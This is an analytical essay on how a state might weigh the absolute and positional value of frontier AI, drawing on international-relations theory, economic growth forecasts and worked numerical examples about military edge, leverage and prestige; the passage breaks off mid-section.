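# Absolute and positional value: what frontier AI is worth to a state, and what can replace it

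## The two kinds of value and how to tell them apart

A government that considers forgoing frontier AI has to work out what it would lose. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the programmes that build them. A country would want some of their potential benefits, such as faster growth, better medicine and more science, even if every other country had them too. Other benefits exist only because rivals lack the technology. An army with better AI than its neighbour's has an edge, but loses it once the neighbour has the same AI.

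The *absolute component* of a state's gain from AI is the part that would remain if its rivals had equal AI. The *positional component* is the part of its gain or loss that comes from being ahead of rivals or behind them. The distinction matters to a government because a bargain can affect the two very differently. If a state and its rival both give up their AI, an edge over that rival may no longer be worth much, but the state still goes without the medicines that AI would have helped it develop.

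Few states really face this choice. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. As of January 2025, it counted mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach the frontier. A *contender* is any state with a realistic chance of building frontier AI itself, whether or not it has done so yet.

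Nobody knows how much frontier AI will be worth, so the value at stake is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth to the state multiplied by its probability. If there is a one-in-four chance of a gain of 200, and otherwise a gain of 20, the expected value is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 20 = 65. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that money, lives and security can be measured on a single scale.

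Speaking of "the state" as one actor with one set of interests is another. Generals, finance ministers, voters and the shareholders of AI companies want different things from AI, and whoever signs a treaty may answer to only some of them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, lists studies of bureaucratic politics, small groups and individual psychology that all undermine the idea of the state as a coherent and rational agent. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, still treats the state as one, as a "methodological decision", because states are the actors best equipped to use violence and a theory of international politics does well to concentrate on them. That is a fair reason for AI too, though a weaker one, since private companies build most of the systems.

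*Renunciation* means forgoing frontier AI, or halting a programme already under way. It is mutual when rival states all do this under one agreement, and unilateral when one state does it while at least one other continues.

A government might also hope for something in return. Dennis and colleagues use *benefit-sharing* for any effort to help other countries access the economic and social benefits of AI, or access them sooner. In practice, that means sharing the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Their definition includes some transfers that would also shift the balance of power, because a country can use a large stock of advanced chips for more than civilian services such as hospitals. It is clearer to keep "benefit-sharing" for transfers that leave relative power largely unchanged, and to use *power-sharing*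 for those that go further, such as handing over unrestricted models or a share in control of the programme.

### The relative-gains debate

Scholars of international relations debated a similar distinction, between absolute and relative gains, in the 1980s and early 1990s. Realists started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make them keep their promises. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued in 1979 (in a passage quoted in Open University teaching material) that two states may pass up a bargain with large gains for both because each fears how the other will use its new strength. Joseph Grieco made a similar argument in 1988, calling states "defensive positionalists" whose first aim is to keep others from improving their relative position. In his account, a state will therefore refuse or leave an arrangement if its partners gain more from it, even if its own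 absolute gains are large. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, replied that states' concern with relative gains depends on the constraints they face.

Robert Keohane and the other institutionalists focused on how much each state itself gains. In *After Hegemony*, which Grieco quotes at length in his notes, Keohane started from premises similar to the realists' about what motivates states, but argued that realist pessimism did not follow from them. He held that states can cooperate where their interests complement each other, and that international institutions affect how far they do. Arthur Stein, another institutionalist, made the underlying assumption explicit. His actors compare outcomes to maximise their own returns, and what the other side gets matters only as far as it changes those returns.

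Grieco also wrote his claim as a formula, and it comes close to separating the two kinds of value. Let P be a state's own payoff from a deal and Q its partner's. The state's utility is then

U = P − k(Q − P)

where k, always above zero, is the state's sensitivity to the gap. Lieshout works through a case in which a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. On Grieco's plain rule the state refuses, since the partner gains more. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just above zero, and the state accepts. (The tipping point is a k of about 0.71.) Lieshout regards this as a defect, because Grieco brought in k to make cooperation harder and here it makes cooperation easier. But the formula has a more useful property. When the two payoffs are equal, the gap term is zero whatever the value of k, and only the state's own payoff is left.

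The problem is k, which describes how much a state minds being outdone. Steve Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, complains that the debate was entirely about which preferences to assume, so no evidence about behaviour could have settled it. He has a point, and a government deciding about AI does not need to know how much states mind a gap. It can instead estimate how its own gains would change if the rival closed the gap.

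### The parity test

If a state's AI stayed the same while its rival's rose to match it, the value the state kept would be absolute and the value it lost would be positional.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives an example from medicine. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The instrument could save many mothers and children in difficult births, but the family kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding it under surgical drapes while they worked. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice.

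By this test, the Chamberlens' forceps had both kinds of value. Difficult births are still safer once every surgeon has forceps, so the added safety was absolute value. The extra custom the family gained from being the only one with the instrument disappears, so that was positional. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the forceps with the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented at Volvo in 1959 and which the company let other manufacturers use without royalties. A seat belt protects its wearer just as well when other cars have them too. By sharing the design, Volvo gave up whatever it could have earned from being the only maker to offer it.

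The Chamberlens collected the fees, and their patients were safer. Unlike a family firm, a state has to count both benefits, because the patients are its own citizens.

The test can also be written as an identity. Let V(x, y) be the value to a state when its own AI is at level x and its rival's is at level y, with 0 standing for no frontier AI. Then the state's total gain, compared with a world in which neither side has any, is

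V(x, y) − V(0, 0) = [V(x, x) − V(0, 0)] + [V(x, y) − V(x, x)]

The bracket that contains V(0, 0) is the absolute part, the gain when both sides move up together from nothing to level x. The bracket that contains V(x, y) is the positional part, the difference made by the rival being at y instead of x. V(x, x) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the equation holds for any numbers. A government therefore can't learn anything about the world from the equation until someone has estimated V(x, x), which often describes a situation that has never existed.

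The absolute part does not contain y, so a rival's progress cannot change it. Every effect of that progress on the state, good or bad, is counted in the positional part, which is zero when the state and its rival are level and usually negative when the rival is ahead.

The value of a deal also depends on the status quo, meaning what a state would be left with if it turned the deal down. One of Lieshout's complaints about Grieco was that Grieco ignored this. A state may loathe an alliance that benefits its partner far more, yet join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. With AI, the alternative depends on what the rival does. A state moves from V(x, y) to V(0, 0) if both sides renounce AI, but to V(0, y) if it does so alone, which may be much worse.

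### Two equal states

Suppose there are two equal states, A and B, and each either develops frontier AI or does not. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop | 60 | 60 |
| Only A develops | 100 (60 absolute, 40 positional) | −20 (20 in spillovers, −40 positional) |
| Only B develops | −20 (20 in spillovers, −40 positional) | 100 (60 absolute, 40 positional) |
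| Neither develops | 0 | 0 |

When both states develop AI, they are at parity, so each state's 60 is entirely absolute. When only A develops it, A gets 100. If B reached A's level, A's value would drop to 60, so 40 of the 100 is positional. B loses 40 by being behind but gains 20 from *spillovers*, the benefits of A's AI that reach B, perhaps as cheaper medicines or published research. B's total is therefore −20.

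The identity alone is not enough to split B's −20. B has no AI, so x is 0, the absolute part is V(0, 0) − V(0, 0), and the whole −20 falls in the positional part. That includes the spillovers, because they would also vanish if A had no AI. But B gets cheaper medicines because somebody has built the AI, not because B is behind. The table therefore lists spillovers separately, on the further assumption that a state with its own AI gains nothing more from them. It also rests on the assumption that B loses exactly as much from A's lead as A gains, though a real lead might well harm B more than it helps A.

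The table includes only two states, which probably overstates the positional component. Snidal (1991) found that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. The table also leaves out *shared harm*, the expected loss from an AI catastrophe, which falls on all states whoever causes it. If A's system caused the catastrophe, B would bear part of the loss despite having built nothing.

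## The absolute component: productivity, health and science

The absolute component, V(x, x) − V(0, 0), compares parity with a world that has no frontier AI, though that world could still have a good deal of other AI. If a government halts its frontier programme, its hospitals and firms can keep using the systems they already have, so the state gives up only what newer systems would have added.

### Three cases

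Suppose AI lets an accountant finish a two-day job in one. The job still takes one day if accountants in a rival country speed up by the same amount, so the gain in output per worker is absolute. A smaller part of the gain is positional, because the accountant's firm can underbid foreign competitors only until the rival catches up. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, includes both effects in its model of the world economy. A country gets cheaper imports when its trading partners adopt AI, but its own exporters become less competitive if they fall behind.

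A new drug cures as many patients at home even if a rival state has it too. The discoverer's profits are less secure, because a rival with equal AI may find a competing drug. The value of a published scientific result is closest to purely absolute, because any number of laboratories can use the result without using it up. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold in London to predict the shapes of proteins, and researchers in almost any country can look up its predictions for free. Being first brings some prestige, which is positional.

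A state can also gain from discoveries it did not make. Suppose a drug brings a country's patients benefits worth $10 billion a year, and they pay $1 billion a year more than it costs to produce. If a domestic firm discovered the drug, that $1 billion stays in the country, which is $10 billion better off. If a foreign firm did, the $1 billion goes abroad, but the country is still $9 billion better off. The domestic firm would also earn profits from foreign patients, but it would have had to pay for the research, including the candidates that failed. Once the patent expires and cheap copies arrive, it hardly matters to patients where the drug came from. This assumes that the foreign firm is willing to sell the drug without a long delay.

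There is some evidence that technology in general works this way. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, points out that euro area payments to owners of intellectual property in the United States have grown fivefold in a decade. Lane takes this as a sign that investment in the leading countries also raises productivity elsewhere, so not every country has to invest as much. The payments alone don't show how much the buyers gained, though presumably they expected to gain more than they paid.

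### What the gains may be worth

Many estimates of AI's economic value multiply the share of tasks that AI will affect by the saving on those tasks and by labour's share of costs. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method for his famously low estimate in 2024. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI made up 20% of the wage bill and that 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which comes to 4.6% of the wage bill. With a saving of 27% on each task, and labour at 57% of costs, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) would rise by about 0.7% over ten years.

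Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon used the same framework and estimated a gain about ten times as large. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), attributes the difference to their inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used results from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, assumed that models would keep improving, and estimated a gain of 20%.

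| | Share of tasks affected | Gain on those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 175% | 20% |

The last figure is 28 times the first, but the formula behind it is reliable only for small changes. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much, so each task costs 64% less. Putting 64% into the formula instead of 175% gives about 7%.

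Newer models add trade and the speed at which firms adopt AI. *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI* summarises OECD work by Filippucci's team. The team combined evidence on single tasks with adoption curves based on earlier technologies, and fed the results into a trade model of 76 economies. If AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, it adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of that range, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, the top of the range rises to just under 1.2 points.

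The IMF working paper also models the world economy by region and finds that AI would raise world output by between 1.3% and nearly 4% over ten years, depending on the productivity estimate it uses. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that AI would add 0.1 to 0.8 points to annual world growth in the medium term, according to The Korea Herald's *IMF sees steady global growth as AI boom offsets trade headwinds*. For the euro area, Canepa's Reuters report on Lane's speech gives at least 1.5 points of extra productivity growth over ten years if AI spreads like the internet, and possibly more than 4 points if it spreads faster.

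The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) takes 0.6 points a year as the midpoint of published estimates. It also calculates that if global productivity grew by 2.7% a year until 2039, instead of about 0.8%, world growth in the 2030s would be the fastest since the 1970s. This scenario illustrates a very large effect and is not a prediction.

Other forecasts are much further apart. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study how automation contributed to past American growth and use the results to simulate the future. According to Coey's summary of the draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. An extra 4% by 2040 averages less than 0.3 percentage points a year. In *Weak links and limits to economic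 growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. The blogger's figure is about a hundred times the annual gain in the draft.

Most of the gap comes from different expectations about *weak links*, the steps in production that delay all the others. Suppose making a product takes ten equally long steps, and AI learns to do eight of them instantly. If all the workers move to the other two steps, output rises fivefold, and further improvement in the eight will not raise it again. If only one step is left for people, the limit is tenfold, and if none is left, labour no longer limits output. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when AI can do the last few steps, and past data are little help in predicting that. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,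 expects large gains only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, whereas the blogger expects automation to come sooner.

Research is the other big uncertainty. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth could feed on itself. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a workshop with economists and AI experts, concludes that the result could be either explosive growth or a limited boost, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how long they take to check.

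The gains in the cautious forecasts come mostly from firms learning to use AI much like today's, which they could still do after a halt at the frontier. A government that believes these forecasts should therefore expect to lose rather less than the full predicted gains by forgoing frontier AI. The explosive forecasts depend on systems that do not exist yet, so a government that believes them should expect to lose most of the predicted gains.

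### From faster tasks to final output

So far the gains are much easier to find in single tasks than in whole economies. Lane cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time for mid-level professional writing by 40%, and another study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour. But the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* notes that such gains are hard to detect in official statistics. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a member of the committee that sets American interest rates also finds AI's effect on aggregate productivity unclear.

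The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment barely rose, but gaps of this size are fairly common and may not reflect a jump in productivity. Output has outgrown or trailed employment by at least two points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist.

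One reason for the lag is that few firms have changed how they work. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that in 2024 only about 4% of businesses across the OECD used AI intensively in their core functions. The World Bank notes that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them first. Spending on reorganisation can even lower measured productivity before the gains appear. A slow start is therefore poor evidence that the eventual gains will be small, but it does delay them, and a government may value later gains less.

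### What GDP misses

Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts goods and services at the price buyers pay, so it measures improvements in health poorly. If AI-designed treatments gave each of a country's 50 million citizens one extra healthy month, and its government valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, the gain would be worth about $417 billion. GDP would include only what the country spent on the treatments, and perhaps some extra output from people who would otherwise have been ill. If a cheap pill replaced an expensive operation, GDP might even fall.

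GDP also undercounts free services. A chatbot that explains a contract to a tenant for free adds nothing directly to GDP, even if the tenant would have paid for the advice. The forecasts above measure productivity, output or income, so they leave out the value of longer lives and of most free services. The health and science part of the absolute component could be larger than all the rest, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

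GDP can also overstate the benefit of AI. AI-related technology investment added about half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to WAM's *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). That figure includes spending on data centres and chips, which is a cost of having AI and makes the country better off only if the systems turn out to be worth the money.

### Using AI and building it

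A hospital saves the same amount of time whether its AI was trained at home or abroad. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar historical argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He holds that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, helps an economy most when it spreads through many industries, which takes a long time and many people trained to apply it. Inventing the technology, or dominating the new industry that makes it, matters less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it made better use of machine tools across its manufacturing. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, while American firms spread computing more widely through the economy. Ding is mainly writing about how growth makes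 states powerful, but his account of where growth comes from can be judged separately.

The recent forecasts fit Ding's view. Luxembourg and Switzerland rank near the top of the OECD's projections alongside the United States, though Dennis and colleagues listed neither as having companies at or near the frontier. In the more optimistic case in *The Global Impact of AI*, output after ten years is 4.4% higher in the EU and Switzerland but only 3.5% in China, which has frontier developers.

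This support is weaker than it looks because the IMF's assumptions largely produce the result. Its model calculates each region's productivity gain by multiplying how much of the region's work AI could affect, how well prepared the region is, and how much access it has to the technology. The main scenarios give every region full access. The equation has no separate term for building frontier systems, so the model could hardly show that building them matters much.

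Full access is also the weak point in applying Ding's history to AI. Once a country had bought a machine tool, the seller could not easily take it back, and local engineers could often copy it. But a frontier model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer or its government can cut off foreign users. A future leader might go further and keep its best systems for its own research, selling only the drugs and designs they produce.

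The IMF paper tests a mild version of this. It assumes, for illustration, that restrictions on chips and other technology halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. Their output after ten years is then about one percentage point lower than with full access, a loss of roughly a third of their gain.

A country shut out completely would do much worse. Filippucci and colleagues ran their model once for each country, each time letting every other country adopt AI. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year from everyone else's AI, or 0.3% over ten years. The best-placed adopters in their central scenario would gain about 10% over the same period. Cheaper imports helped the country left out, but its producers lost sales to foreign firms that used AI.

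The experiment shows that buying goods made with AI is a poor substitute for using AI. It does not show that a country must build its own AI, because the countries that adopted AI in the model did not have to build it. It also measures only income, so it leaves out benefits such as better health from new drugs, which a country could import without adopting AI.

In the two-state example, B gets 20 in spillovers when only A develops AI, a third of the 60 that each state gets at parity. The OECD result suggests that 20 is too high, at least for the economic part, if B can only buy goods made with A's AI. It is probably too low if B can use A's best systems freely.

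A state that builds frontier AI gains some things that a mere user does not, most obviously profits for its domestic developers. How much they will earn is uncertain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns investors that the productivity gains may go to AI's customers rather than its suppliers. Barhoumi and colleagues report the opposite worry, that economies of scale in computing and data could let a few firms take most of the market. Profits earned from a state's own citizens only move money within the country. Profits from foreigners are a real gain, but they are partly positional because some of them disappear when a rival offers an equally good system.

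Tax revenue is a stronger reason to want developers at home. Many governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and IMF head Kristalina Georgieva expects AI to shift income from workers to the owners of capital (Khaleej Times, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). If that happens and many of those owners are abroad, a government could lose revenue even while its citizens enjoy cheaper services. It might recover some by taxing sales or imported digital services, but it would have less control over the firms earning the profits.

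AI systems trained mainly on English-language data from rich countries may work badly elsewhere. The World Bank wants poorer countries to have AI that works in local languages, suits local conditions and runs on phones with a weak connection. Building such systems requires local data and skilled people but not a frontier programme, since developers can adapt existing models or build small ones, for example to help farmers identify crop diseases.

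Security of supply is harder for a state to get without building its own system. A state whose hospitals and banks depend on a foreign system could lose access in a trade dispute or a war. Owning a system protects against that, and the protection keeps some of its value even at parity between rivals, because supplies can also fail for reasons unrelated to rivalry. A supplier's power to threaten a cut-off, however, is positional.

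Some countries gain from the building of frontier AI without competing to build it themselves. Georgieva said that the AI investment boom could raise growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage points in advanced Asian economies and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in emerging ones, many of which supply hardware. If the leading states all stopped building frontier AI, these suppliers would lose orders even though they had not given up anything themselves.

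### Shared harm and delay

All these gains are gross, so a government should subtract the shared harm from a possible AI catastrophe before deciding what frontier AI is worth to it. That harm belongs in the absolute component because the danger remains when the rival reaches parity. It may well increase, since two programmes could then cause a disaster.

Suppose both states in the example develop AI, and there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would reduce each state's value by 1,000. The expected harm to each state is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which cuts its gain from 60 to 40. A 6% chance would cancel the whole gain. If only A developed AI and the risk stayed at 2%, B's value would fall from −20 to −40. These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented. The true probability is unknown and disputed, and some people would refuse to assign the loss a number at all.

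The harm may also arrive before most of the benefits. Jones points out that weak links slow economic gains but can make damage easier, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. Most of the economy would need other improvements before it gained much from an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, but a criminal could already use that AI to attack the financial system. It also seems inconsistent to expect AI powerful enough for 30% growth but assume it is no riskier than much weaker systems.

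A halt may only delay a gain, or it may eliminate it. Economists compare the two outcomes with a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. At 3% a year, a gross gain of 60 that arrives five years late is worth 60 / 1.03⁵ = 51.8 today. The delay reduces the gain's value by 8.2, while a permanent halt would eliminate all 60. At 7%, the same delay reduces it by 17.2. Governments can't always be sure that a five-year pause won't become permanent. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will, the expected loss at 3% is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 8.2, or about 21.

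The average doesn't show that some of the people who wait lose permanently, however low the discount rate. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a five-year delay means 50,000 people die who would have lived, and the drug's eventual arrival does nothing for them.

But the delay could also save lives if people use the time to make AI safer. Without a pause, the net gain in the example is 60 − 20 = 40. If five years of safety work halve the shared harm from 20 to 10, the net gain after the pause is 50, which is worth 50 / 1.03⁵ = 43.1 today, so waiting is slightly better. The state would do better not to wait if the pause left the shared harm above about 13.6.

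## The positional component: military edge, leverage and prestige

In the two-state example, if A is the only state with frontier AI, A gains an extra 40 and B loses 40. That figure combines several advantages that work differently. A lead in AI may help a state win wars, let it pressure countries that depend on it, or raise its standing in the world. Outside the example, one state's gain does not always equal another's loss.

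### Positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. A growing economy can produce more cars but not many more top jobs. People who want those jobs have to outrank other applicants, so they study for longer, employers then ask for more qualifications, and everyone ends up spending more years competing for the same jobs.

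The American economist Robert Frank calls goods "positional" when their value depends heavily on comparison. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses two choices to illustrate why housing is more positional than holidays. Most people would choose a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 over one of 4,000 where others have 6,000. But most would also choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one.

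Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. A degree, for example, helps less in a job hunt when every applicant has one. Frontier AI is partly positional in this sense, and it may also help a state win things that are positional in Hirsch's sense, such as the top rank among the great powers.

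Spending on positional goods can cancel out. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, describes a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe to see better. Soon the whole crowd is on tiptoe and nobody has a better view. Frank applies the same reasoning to arms. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but one that is less well armed could lose its independence, so each country moves money from consumption to weapons. If two equal rivals each spend an extra 10 on missiles, neither gains an advantage and each has 10 less for everything else.

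The argument depends on arms being more positional than whatever the money would otherwise buy. Frank notes that there would be no arms race if comparisons mattered equally for both. His critics Kashdan and Klein call it a shaky assumption that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the things Frank wants to tax. The assumption is safer for states and weapons than for families and houses, because a state that falls behind in weapons can lose its independence, while a family with a slightly smaller house faces no comparable loss.

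Competing over frontier AI is less wasteful than competing over missiles, because much of the spending also buys absolute gains. Only the extra spending meant purely to get ahead is wasted.

It also matters whether states care about their rank or their distance from rivals. If two rivals both halve their programmes, the leader is still first, but its lead has halved too. *Cardinal Sins?*, an economics paper on status among consumers, finds that when consumers care about distance, the spending pattern that is best for society can leave the rich worse off than free competition would. A leading state might likewise lose from a mutual cut that benefits the two states taken together.

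### Military edge

A military lead gains value unevenly as it grows. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

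Suppose B has 200 nuclear warheads. A can destroy half of them in a surprise attack and shoot down 90% of those that B then launches. On average, ten still hit A, which is enough to deter any sane government. Now suppose better AI lets A destroy 95% of the warheads on the ground. Ten survive and, on average, one gets through. If interceptions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so A still can't safely attack despite this large improvement.

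So a secure deterrent can make even a large lead worth little in the most serious conflicts, though the lead may still help A in smaller ones where nobody would use nuclear weapons. But if A gets close to stopping every warhead, a small further improvement could be worth a great deal. B can make that point harder to reach, for instance by building another 200 warheads, which would double the average number that get through. Both states would then have spent a lot of money, and their relative positions would be roughly unchanged.

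Defence matters as much as attack here. A missile shield that works makes B less safe, because B relies on being able to hit back. The government that builds the shield may still regard it as harmless because it can't kill anyone abroad. Hendrycks and his co-authors list an anti-missile system that removes a rival's ability to retaliate as a possible superweapon.

B can easily lose more from A's lead than A gains. If A was already fairly safe, the lead adds only some security and influence, while B may lose the ability to refuse A's demands. Suppose A still gains 40 from the lead but B loses 100 instead of 40. When only A develops AI, A then has 100 and B has 20 − 100 = −80, for a total of 20, compared with 120 at parity.

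A may not keep its full 40 either. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state afraid of falling hopelessly behind may sabotage its rival's AI programme, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that people take the idea seriously, but not that states usually act on it. Still, a leader has to pay for protection against sabotage and faces some risk of it.

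Between allies, a lead can benefit both sides. As long as NATO holds together, the United States is committed to defending the Netherlands, so better American military AI poses little threat to the Dutch and may even make them safer. Whether a lead harms another state therefore depends on what that state expects the leader to do with it.

### Coercive leverage

A state has coercive leverage when others need something it can withhold. In AI this could be advanced chips, a model, or cloud computing (computing power rented in someone else's data centre).

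Suppose a third country, C, has no frontier AI and buys access to A's models. The access is worth 30 a year to C, net of the price, and A earns 5 a year from the sale. If A cut C off, C would lose 30 a year and A only 5, so A can credibly demand concessions that leave C worse off by up to 30 a year. If B offers models worth 25 a year to C, C would lose only 5 by switching, and A would lose most of its leverage even though C has built no frontier AI of its own.

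Parity between A and B thus weakens each one's leverage over other countries, provided that A and B compete. If they agree to cut C off together, C is as exposed as before. When B catches up, A loses its leverage over B but may keep it over the countries that are still behind.

Chips give a state more lasting leverage than models do, because they are much harder to copy. *2028* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The United States shares this leverage with other countries. The essay also credits companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The Netherlands can therefore put pressure on much larger states without a frontier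 AI programme of its own.

A state can also lose leverage over time. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that Western control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of it after a decade. They say Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this estimate, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. The same part describes Chinese buyers who got around the controls by seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

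Using leverage may weaken it faster, because a country that has lost its supplier once has a strong reason to find another. Anthropic disagrees in the case of China, arguing that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the American export controls began, and that there is little evidence China will catch up.

A successful threat mostly moves value from one state to another, though a concession may hurt C more than it helps A. If A carries out the threat, C loses 30 and A loses 5. C may also spend money on a mediocre system of its own to protect itself against a cut-off that never comes. On the other hand, A might use its leverage to make C guard dangerous models against theft, which could leave both countries safer.

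### Prestige

At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they came in at the same time through three separate doors.

Status can mean a state's rank, which is what the three leaders were worried about, or its membership of a select group such as the great powers. Larson, Paul and Wohlforth use both meanings in *Status and World Order*. Rank is the positional good closest to zero-sum, because only one state can be first, and when another state takes first place, every other state either keeps its rank or drops by one.

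Membership is different because a group can grow. The essay *The Delusion of Peak China* points out that status loses value as more states hold it, so rising powers dilute the clubs they want to join. But the total value may still increase. If membership is worth 20 to each of two members, the total is 40. If three more join and the value to each member falls to 12, the total is 60. Each original member has lost 8, which explains why they might refuse to admit others.

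States will pay a lot for either kind of status. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady argues that many government purchases that seem wasteful are *Veblen goods*, which people want more as the price goes up because owning them shows what the owner can afford. Her examples include space programmes and weapons that a country doesn't need and can't maintain. A reviewer of the book for the Independent Institute asks why Brazil acquired an aircraft carrier and Argentina did not, and why India has two and Pakistan none.

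AI only partly fits this pattern. A vast data centre shows off its owner's wealth, but the R1 model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, impressed much of the world because it had reportedly cost so little to train.

Prestige also depends on what others believe. A secret system brings a state no prestige, even if it provides a military edge, and a state that people wrongly think is ahead still gets prestige. Applying the parity test to prestige therefore means imagining a rival that everyone believes to be equal.

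States can sometimes avoid a contest for rank by disagreeing about how to measure it. One government can boast of the most capable models, another of the safest, and a third of the most widely used. In a doctoral thesis on how states compete for status, Beaumont argues that ambiguity about status is a social good that states would be wise to preserve. A single official league table of national AI would make it harder for several governments to feel successful at once.

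The things that bring prestige also change. France wanted nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly because great powers had them, but in the 1990s Ukraine could improve its standing by giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. If governments came to see frontier AI as reckless, a state might gain prestige by going without it.

How much governments care about prestige is hard to establish. Steven Ward, in one of the books reviewed in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, calls status the most compelling explanation for why rising powers try to overturn the international order. But researchers have reached conflicting results when testing whether states are more likely to fight if they get less recognition than their power would suggest. They have variously found that such states are more likely to fight, that they are not, and that it depends on the period. Motives are also hard to infer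 from what governments buy, because an aircraft carrier is both a warship and a symbol, and outsiders can't easily tell which one the government wanted.

### Three hard cases

An AI system that only finds and repairs software flaws appears to have absolute value. Anthropic reports that, with its Mythos Preview model, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs protect everyone who uses Firefox, including people in rival states.

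The parity test gives a less simple answer, because if B gets an equally good system, it can both repair its own software and search for flaws in A's. If repair beats attack, A stays safe at parity and the value is absolute. Otherwise, A was safe only because B was behind, and the value was positional. The builder's peaceful intentions do not settle the question, because a perfect defence could threaten B if B relied on cyberattacks to deter A, much as it might rely on missiles.

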